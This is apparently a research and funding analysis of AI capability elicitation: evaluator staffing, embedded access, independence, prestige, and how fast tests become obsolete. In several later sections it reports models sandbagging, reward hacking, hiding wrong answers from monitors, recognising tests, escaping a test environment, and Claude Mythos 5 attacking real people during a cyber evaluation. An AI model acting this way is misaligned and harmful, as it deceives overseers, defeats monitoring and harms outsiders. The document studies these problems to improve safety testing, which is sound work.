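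Government teams are small too. In the 2025 count, AISI has 50 technical staff and 25 in governance, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has only ten. Founders Pledge writes that both institutes and the European AI Office have to subcontract or rely on outside experts just to meet their basic duties. The people who would apply better elicitation methods are therefore short of time, and are unlikely to invent many themselves while they have new models to test.

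### What companies already pay for

The companies' own product teams may matter more than any of these groups. A company that sells coding agents has a financial reason to improve its model's performance through better prompts, tools and training. Arb Research puts the number of staff who shape models' behaviour after initial training at more than 500 "in some sense". If these people already find nearly everything a model can do, a funder of elicitation research is paying for results the companies would have produced anyway.

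For software and similar skills, this argument is fairly strong. In a 2024 experiment with GPT-4, METR's extra tools and prompts added little to what OpenAI's own training had already brought out. Companies now also share some of what they know with outside testers. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex software, a "railfree" version of the model and access to its raw reasoning. An outside researcher who spent a grant on designing a slightly better coding scaffold would probably duplicate work at OpenAI.

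Testers in these areas may need more hard tasks rather than better elicitation, which is an argument for paying people to build benchmarks. In the same month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities and wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

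The argument is much weaker for dangerous abilities that have no customers. No product team profits from finding the best way to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and companies train their models to refuse. The argument is also much weaker for hidden abilities. A developer would lose money if its model underperformed on every task, so someone would look for the cause, but product teams would lose nothing if it underperformed only on safety tests.

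Product teams also have little use for an upper limit on what a model can do. They need to know which of two methods gives a better product, and they can stop once it is good enough. A developer making an inability argument needs to know how much ability the best method might still miss. To find out, researchers have to run experiments that don't improve the next release, such as hiding a known ability and trying to recover it.

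Knowledge inside a company doesn't always reach the people who run its safety tests. The gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores for the same model on AI research tasks suggests that the testing lacked ordinary effort rather than an undiscovered technique. Arb Research lists under-elicitation as a standing criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and "extreme underelicitation" as one of Meta. A company could fix much of this by moving a few engineers from product work to testing, which would cost a philanthropist nothing. A philanthropist can't order that move, but an outside study showing the size of the shortfall might embarrass the company into making it.

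Secrecy limits how much anyone else benefits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. A company has the same reason to keep its best elicitation methods private. AISI, academics and the developers of open-weight models would then have to rediscover them, so a grant that produced public methods would be useful even if a company already had better ones.

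Commercial elicitation also makes elicitation for safety more expensive. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree, especially given the pay AI companies offer. The same engineers can do either job, so a boom in commercial elicitation draws people away from safety testing and the research behind it.

The field for a funder is therefore narrower than the term "elicitation" suggests. Companies will keep improving ordinary performance without outside funding, but they have much less reason to work on dangerous domains, uncooperative models, or the size of the error in capability measurements, and little reason to publish what they find.

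### Access to models as a resource

Money and staff help little if testers can't use the best methods. In the experiments, fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities far better than prompting did, but testers who can only send prompts to a finished model can't fine-tune it. Only the developer can give these testers access to a version without refusals, the model's raw reasoning and earlier versions from training, and that access would help them as much as a sizeable grant.

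Developers granted more of this access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and see the raw reasoning. Other work had tighter terms. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions.

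In September Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Several arrangements followed within about two months.

| Evaluator | Company | Staff and time | Subject | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from building and using its models | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
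| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine their training or oversight | Publishing what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| METR | OpenAI | Not stated | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run; tests of its monitors | Access only to the agreed run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | No results on internal-only models |
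| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not stated | The internal workings of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement is the most generous. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic can require redactions but can no longer veto METR's reports. It gave the six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and it also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

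This kind of access can produce results quickly. In an earlier exercise, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

OpenAI's version has disappointed many of the people who wanted it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the evaluators have narrow assignments and no access to the company's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before it can talk substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had fired in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work,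 that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

At least one of the evaluators agrees about the access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and that Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of organisations, but thinks the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

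For elicitation, the subjects in the table matter more than this dispute. None of the four assignments in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is to find an upper limit on a dangerous capability. OpenAI says the first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards. METR will run "elicitation experiments", but to look for misbehaviour rather than capability. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closer with one of its four questions, which is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. The answer depends partly on how much a model can work out unobserved.

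The new access therefore supports alignment and control arguments more than inability arguments, which fits the developers' move away from inability. It also takes up scarce staff. Apollo Research had about 19 people in 2025, so six of them for four months is a large commitment, and METR has six people at Anthropic. These teams have little time left for research on methods, although they may learn things about elicitation that no outsider could.

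Apollo Research has made the fullest case for embedding evaluators. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late to prevent harm the model does inside the company before then. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignore their findings. A funder can help with resources but has little influence over access or how companies respond to findings.

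### Who pays the evaluators

Companies could easily pay for all this testing themselves, but evaluators mostly don't want them to, because a tester who depends on a company has a reason to reassure it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies and take no payment that depends on what they find. It also asks for funding arrangements that would continue after an unflattering report.

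METR comes closest to this among the larger groups. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Barnes earlier wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but METR now rules out donations from employees of the leading ones, according to its website. It accepts "significant free tokens" from the companies, which would be expensive to buy. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing.

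Others have closer commercial ties. Epoch AI lists paid or collaborative work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI aims to charge at least what industry consultants would, so that its donors don't subsidise its clients. Goodfire is a company that uses its own software in its OpenAI assessment, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even if that report is wrong, interpretability has evidently begun to attract private investment, so a count of grants understates its resources as well.

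Some critics think charitable funding doesn't solve the problem. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that wealthy people both invest in AI companies and fund the charities that create the evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies had the same relationship with the groups that inspected them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke its authority at any time, and that the two organisations' employees are too close socially. METR discloses such ties and says it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff.

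Bak-Coleman documents connections but no case of anyone changing a finding because of them. In its November report, METR also told readers that Anthropic had removed important evidence and described, as far as it could, what was missing. An evaluator anxious to please is unlikely to have done that. But trust also depends on appearances. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the ties would trust an assessment materially less, and the critics have a point on that test.

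Independence is especially valuable in elicitation because a reassuring score doesn't show whether the tester gave up early, which even an honest tester might do to meet a deadline. AI companies can pay for plenty of elicitation, but they can't give the results the credibility of independent testing. The donors who can fund independent testing are supporting a few small teams that have to compete with AI companies for staff.

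## Testing the claim that elicitation work has less prestige

Grants alone could not fix low prestige, because good researchers will avoid elicitation if they expect it to earn them less respect or a worse career than interpretability. The claim that elicitation has less prestige is plausible, but it is hard to find anyone who makes it about elicitation specifically. The closest arguments are about why interpretability attracts so many people.

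*A rocket interpretability analogy*, a LessWrong post, suggests that interpretability dominates alignment research partly because it could help companies build more capable models. Several commenters preferred simpler explanations. One wrote that interpretability is an area where "you can actually get traction and do well-scoped projects". Others pointed out that people readily recognise its results as progress, that academics find it less strange than most alignment work, and that it teaches well-paid machine learning engineering skills. Another commenter wondered whether people who already had those skills were simply choosing interpretability.

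The commenters were comparing against vaguer kinds of alignment research, and most of the advantages they listed also apply to elicitation. Someone who hides an ability in a model and tries to recover it has a well-defined project and can tell whether the method worked. Fine-tuning models is also ordinary machine learning engineering. If elicitation does have less prestige, there must be another reason.

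### Where new researchers apply

Fellowship applications offer a rough test. MATS is a research fellowship that places about 120 people per round in "streams" run by mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026, and that the 804 who passed screening then chose streams. A companion analysis, *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, groups 34 of the streams by subject. In the table, "selected" means that at least one stream in the group ranked the applicant.

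| Subject | Streams | Applicants | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 (8.6%) |
| AI control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 (9.4%) |

More people applied to evaluation streams, but there were also more of those streams to choose from. At least 499 of the 804 applicants must have applied to both subjects, because 604 and 699 add up to 499 more than 804. The figures also leave out Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and selects applicants separately. The evaluation group includes some streams on biological risk and robustness to attack, so its applicants weren't necessarily interested in elicitation. Still, 87% of the people who got this far were willing to work on dangerous-capability evaluations, which is hard to reconcile with a strong aversion to the subject.

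Interpretability used to be more dominant. It featured in 52% of MATS fellows' presentations in the winter of 2023–24, but made up under a quarter of the streams in the 2026 analysis. In spring 2026, SPAR, a part-time research programme, offered more than 130 projects, of which 18 were on interpretability and about 58 were on alignment, evaluations and control combined. These numbers measure what mentors offered rather than what applicants admired, but an applicant who wants to work on evaluations now has plenty of openings.

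Interpretability has a very visible career path. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda lists 15 papers at top conferences and seven former fellows who now do interpretability research at leading AI companies. Two more lead research teams at AISI, so starting in interpretability evidently doesn't keep people out of organisations that test models. Elicitation research can also reach a top conference, as *The Elicitation Game* did at ICML in 2025, although one paper doesn't show how often reviewers accept such work.

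Employers seem to value experience in evaluation. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS gave expertise in evaluating language models as an example of what can get a former fellow considered for safety research at a leading AI company. MATS did not break down hiring difficulty by agenda, so we can't tell from the interviews whether elicitation jobs are harder to fill.

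Some evaluators are also well known outside the field. TIME magazine put Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, on its 2025 list of influential people in AI, as MATS mentions when advertising its fellowship. Even the essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* describes evaluations as "a go-to project" for people who want to prevent extinction and as an influential part of safety work.

Most of this attention goes to organisations that run tests and publish the results. Research on methods may get much less. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy described the science of capability evaluation as underdeveloped. Its list of open questions included some basic ones, such as how to measure the human effort that goes into prompts and scaffolds, and how quickly the returns on more effort diminish.

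### Reasons researchers might stay away

Elicitation results go out of date quickly, but that can't be enough to put researchers off. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, and Open Philanthropy still had no shortage of good proposals to build them. When it wrote its call for proposals, the best score on FrontierMath had already risen from under 2% at the benchmark's release to 25%.

Elicitation may also look more like a craft than a science. METR based its 2024 elicitation guidelines on "qualitative experience" and published them before running a full evaluation that followed them. A researcher who wants to discover general principles might find that unattractive.

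The MATS analysis, which used applicants' scores to predict which of them the streams would select, gives some indirect evidence on this claim. In interpretability, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of selection by about 3.2. For evaluation streams, the most predictive score was machine learning engineering, and the same increase multiplied the odds by only about 1.4. Software engineering mattered even less. The scores therefore didn't capture a clear profile of what evaluation mentors wanted, though the mentors weren't simply looking for engineers. An ambitious student can work out how to prepare for interpretability more easily than for evaluation. However, the evaluation streams covered a wider mix of subjects, which could explain the difference.

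Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that developers strictly limit access to model weights because the weights cost tens of millions of dollars to produce and a leak could help people misuse the model or threaten national security. Researchers who get access may be unable to publish their most interesting findings, as METR discovered when Anthropic redacted its October assessment.

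How much secrecy harms a career depends on the person. The hiring managers MATS interviewed learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's recommendation, than from publications. Someone already at METR or AISI can therefore do unpublished work and still find another job in the field. Newcomers have fewer such contacts, and MATS (2026) recommends that reviewers keep looking at applicants' publication records, which it calls the most consistent signal across its rounds. Secrecy therefore probably deters students and academics most.

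Some elicitation methods are too dangerous to publish in full, whoever owns the model. According to *The Singapore Consensus*, which draws on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, a company or country may want to tell others that a new system poses a global risk, but methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". In 2023, ARC Evals, the group that became METR, removed complete transcripts and detailed accounts of its agents' strengths and weaknesses from a report, according to its *Managing risks of our own work*. Its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk overall, but some reviewers had significant concerns. Other safety researchers could ask for the missing material.

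This restriction affects elicitation science less than it affects dangerous-capability testing. Researchers who hid abilities in models mostly used harmless tasks, so they could publish their methods. The restriction becomes a problem when researchers want to know whether those methods also work on biological weapons capabilities, where the answer matters most for an inability argument.

The last proposed cause is that developers gain little from finding more danger, because doing so may only delay a release. *Why eval startups fail* (2025) makes a similar point about pay: an evaluation company can earn no more than its customers' contracts, while better training can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer. Its example is three researchers who evaluated agents at Epoch AI, then left to found a company that makes training tools for agents. Three people are weak evidence, and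 they left for money rather than prestige. A developer can also choose to look hard for danger, as OpenAI did before it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity.

### The worry about speeding up AI

Some researchers object to this work because they think it makes AI more capable. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, reported a widespread belief among people worried about AI takeover that measuring general capabilities "may be actively counterproductive". This objection is ethical, but it would hurt recruitment in the same way as low prestige.

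There is at least one real example: Auto-GPT, an early program that turned a language model into an agent. Its developer said a description of ARC Evals' tests had inspired it. ARC Evals thought someone would soon have built a similar program anyway, and pointed out that developers had already independently created LangChain, another tool for building agents.

Christiano, who had supported the creation of ARC Evals, argued for sharing more information about model capabilities. He reasoned that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and that governments respond to evidence of what AI can do. He also argued that the people pushing progress fastest already know the models well, so published information mostly helps everybody else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the downsides.

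Part of the argument concerns timing. If better agents bring powerful AI forward by one day, a day of safety work is lost. But companies would have found the easiest improvements later, so later progress is slower, and Christiano guessed that this recovers about half a day. A day of safety work is also probably worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, so the recovered half day roughly makes up for the day lost.

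Some of this is now outdated. Christiano thought that agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. But in 2025, *The Singapore Consensus* described a model that wrote "let's hack" while finding programs that passed the tests without solving the problem. Companies also now invest heavily in agents, and by Christiano's own reasoning, when an area already gets a lot of investment, less of the time lost by speeding it up is regained later. But an outside researcher can add much less to what the companies are already doing, so their work would also lose less time.

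The objection is most reasonable when someone publishes a new scaffold or training method that improves agents in general. It is weak against an experiment that measures how much of a hidden ability existing methods recover, because the result doesn't improve any product.

### When low prestige means underinvestment

If elicitation does have less prestige than interpretability, researchers may have correctly judged it to be less useful, in which case prestige is a good guide to what to work on. Or they may get less credit for equally useful work, in which case too few of them will do it.

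Let *v* be how much the next result in an agenda would help safety, and *k* the credit a researcher gets for each unit of help. If researchers go where they earn the most credit, they will move between elicitation (*E*) and interpretability (*I*) until

*k*ᴇ × *v*ᴇ = *k*ɪ × *v*ɪ

If elicitation earns half as much credit for equally useful work, people will keep moving into interpretability until the next result there is only half as useful as the next one in elicitation. A funder could then do more good by drawing people back. But if the credit is fair and elicitation is less useful, people will leave only until the next result is equally useful in both fields, and a funder has no reason to draw them back.

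The view that the work is less useful has some support. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* raises the concern that much of it follows the pattern "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done", and says that proposals often fail all four of its criteria. One criterion is that researchers can measure the result with scientific rigour. This criterion is a good reason to be sceptical of many new tests, but it also supports research that makes testing more rigorous.

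The argument that elicitation researchers get too little credit rests mostly on an analogy. People who prepare data for machine learning have long complained that those who build the models get the credit, although bad data can ruin a model. Elicitation may have the same problem. A company that reports a score names the model and the benchmark, but rarely the person whose prompts or training produced the score. Unequal credit would help explain why so many researchers proposed benchmarks to Open Philanthropy. Another explanation is that researchers knew Open Philanthropy would pay for benchmarks, because it had run a call for them in 2023.

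MATS could test this claim with two survey questions, asking applicants to rank research subjects before they see the list of mentors, then to rank them again as if every subject offered the same chance of a job and a publication. Applicants who switched to elicitation in the second ranking would be avoiding it for the sake of their careers, and better fellowships or guaranteed publication might bring them in. Those who still ranked it low would need a better argument that the work matters.

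## Estimating how long better elicitation stays useful

Even if better pay or surer publication drew more researchers into elicitation, their results would take months or years to reach the people who test models, and by then the decision they were meant to inform might depend on something else. Better elicitation can no longer change a safety decision once models acquire the dangerous capability, once they recognise tests so readily that a low score means little, or once testers run out of tasks that are both hard enough and possible to grade.

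### When the model acquires the capability

Once a model has a dangerous ability, careful measurement can't show that the ability is absent. In hacking, the strongest models took less than eight months to go from their first success on AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into from start to finish without human help, to beating the hardest one every time. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview achieved the first success in April by completing The Last Ones, which simulates a small and weakly defended company. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the same model did better. It also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial control system that every earlier model had failed to get through.

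AISI deliberately included a weak path in its earlier ranges for models to find. It did not include one in Zero Energy, its hardest range. AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps to follow many best practices in cyber defence.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
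| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for its successor. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

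Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses the limits of the result. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to conclude that a customer could break into a real company with the public version. They give a developer much weaker grounds for reviving an inability argument, which would require showing that the model would have failed without the head start.

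The change was abrupt, which should worry anyone planning research. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and OpenAI's next major model solved it in every run that finished. There was no intermediate model with a score of 20% or 30% from which a developer could have seen that its safety margin was shrinking.

METR's time horizons cover a wider range of work. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model should complete half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes forecasting in January that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

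METR published its latest results on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had already reached a level that Cotra gave only a 20% chance of being exceeded by December.

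One statistical reason for caution about this trend is that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, according to a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026). Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That makes some of the early progress less impressive, but the gains of 2026 came at task lengths where difficulty does rise steadily.

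The other objection is more damaging. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew more slowly than the extrapolations predict, so the real delay could be longer. For claims about messy work, such as running an AI research project, better elicitation may therefore stay useful for much longer than METR's trend suggests. Naam's findings give little reason to expect the same for hacking, where a model can check at once whether an attack worked.

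### When the model suspects a test

In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reported that, in AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such suspicion undermines alignment tests far more easily than capability tests, so this figure, which comes from alignment tests, does not show that every test of the model is meaningless.

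A model that suspects it is being watched can spoil an alignment test just by behaving well. To spoil a capability test, it must recognise that the test concerns a dangerous ability, prefer a low score, and hold back in a way that testers neither notice nor undo. If *r*, *d* and *u* are the probabilities of those three steps, each given the steps before it, then the probability that a model with the ability scores low because of sandbagging is at most *r* × *d* × *u*. Even with *r* at 96%, the product is small if models almost never decide to hold back. A model might instead respond to its suspicion by trying harder.

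The evidence on *d* was fairly reassuring a year ago. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's first trends report, says that models could sandbag when told to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. A model might have done so without AISI noticing. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR check for this and conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR added that extending the approach to better models would take considerable work.

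That check is getting weaker, which raises *u*. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in AISI's pre-release tests, many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. GPT-6 Astra's success at hiding deliberate wrong answers from OpenAI's monitor fits this pattern. Testers can still use fine-tuning, which undoes most sandbagging when they have correct examples to train on. So awareness threatens the window mainly in domains where testers lack such examples, and even there only if a model has some reason to hold back.

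The evidence is less clear for alignment tests. During automated audits, Anthropic has investigators use interpretability tools to read its models' internal states. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this shape a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. A high rate of awareness would do no harm if the model behaved the same way regardless, which cheema calls evaluation invariance.

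During an AISI cyber test in July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being tested. A model's stated suspicion that a scenario isn't real isn't always a good explanation of its conduct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is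 real.

### When tests stop measuring

Evaluators now say they are running short of usable tests. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The simplest cause is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. With so few tasks near the limit, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that METR often had to guess how long a person would need for the longest tasks.

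Let *H* be the present time horizon and *D* the time it takes to double. If a suite's hardest tasks take a person *T* hours, the best models will reach them in about

*D* × log₂(*T*/*H*)

months. Suppose *H* is 40 hours and *D* is 3.6 months. If testers need five months to build a suite, as AISI did for Zero Energy, and want it to last a year after that, *T* has to be about 1,060 hours, or half a working year. Hardly anybody will pay experts to spend six months on a task just to learn how difficult it is. Naam's figures imply that tasks resembling real work could be much shorter than this, but such tasks are usually harder to grade.

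METR's tests could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities in June, so METR used past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR judged that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one contest in training a small language model quickly, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher (METR published the summary in November). Both judgements may well be sound, but they rest partly on what Anthropic chose to share, and better elicitation on the old tasks would not have improved them.

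More open-ended tasks avoid the ceiling but are harder to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that METR tried. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like the first take hours of expert attention per attempt, so testers can't run the thousands of attempts that reinforcement learning or a study of large budgets would need. Closer access doesn't guarantee an answer either. Much of the evidence METR saw inside Anthropic in October had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

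Cybersecurity testers can renew their tests more easily. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks about exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. New flaws appear all the time, so testers can keep rebuilding the benchmark. Each new version lets them compare models again, but it can't support a claim that a model lacks an ability if other tests have already shown that the model has it.

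High scores can mislead too, because models sometimes cheat. AISI treats its count of cheating in evaluations as a lower bound because its monitor may miss cases. When a configuration error made one cyber test impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

Thorough elicitation has also become risky. AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and after the July incident it paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work around the start of October, including live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These limits are sensible, but they make the tests a little less like a real attack, so AISI may now miss some capability it would have found before.

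### Uses that outlast the inability argument

A developer that admits its model is dangerous still has to decide how strong its safeguards should be, which depends on how fast, cheap and noticeable an attack could be. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so a company that reviewed suspicious accounts once a day would be too slow to stop a similar attack.

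Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* helps to show where defenders might concentrate. The model averaged 100% on individual challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. Detection therefore looks like a good defence to invest in, but only if 52% is close to the best the model can do. If testers missed much of its ability to evade, defenders would be relying on a false claim that the model can't reliably avoid detection.

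Refusals need similar scrutiny. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker making eight would still have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. They aren't, and OpenAI also tracks risky users across conversations, but someone has to measure how much a persistent attacker can extract before the company reacts.

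Elicitation can also trigger a company's own rules. A rule that requires stronger protections at a certain capability needs only one convincing success, which is much easier for testers to establish than an upper limit. OpenAI acted even sooner, when test results left it unable to rule out the "Critical" level. Better elicitation makes such a rule take effect earlier. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the best models finished hacking tasks about seven times as long with a large token budget as with a small one, a difference of 2.8 doublings. If hacking ability doubled every 3.6 months, a tester who used only the small budget would notice a given capability about ten months late. METR measured that doubling time on other kinds of task, so the ten months is only illustrative, but even half that delay would span several releases.

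Smaller and open-weight models provide a steady supply of claims that still need testing. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open-weight model about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a longer gap for hacking. On those figures, open-weight models should reach GPT-6 Astra's level between December 2026 and April 2027. The danger could arrive sooner, because the estimates are based on benchmarks and an attacker who has the weights can train the model further on hacking. Defenders can use elicitation on a closed model to learn what anyone may be able to download within a few months, and on open models to check whether they have caught up.

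Finally, people who hand safety research to AI models will want to know that the models are performing as well as they can. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models may have lacked the judgement, or METR may have asked in the wrong way. A future model might also deliberately underperform on this sort of work. Telling these possibilities apart is a problem for elicitation science, and it becomes more important as models improve. It is also the field's hardest problem, because nobody has a correct answer to train the model on and grading is slow. Developers will fund some of this work because they want good research assistants in general, but they could easily miss a weakness confined to safety research.

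### Windows by domain

The ranges below are measured from December 2026. They are rough judgements from this evidence, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two.

| Claim | Window | What will probably close it |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest models can't break into hardened networks | Closed | Capability |
| The best open-weight models can't either | 0 to 4 months | Capability |
| The strongest models can't help experts make new biological weapons | 6 to 18 months | Capability, or tests that nobody can safely grade |
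| The strongest models can't replace AI researchers | 6 to 24 months | Lack of gradable tests |
| Models can't plan serious harm without a monitor noticing | 6 to 24 months | Capability |
| A given smaller model can't do these things | Reopens with each release | Depends on the model |

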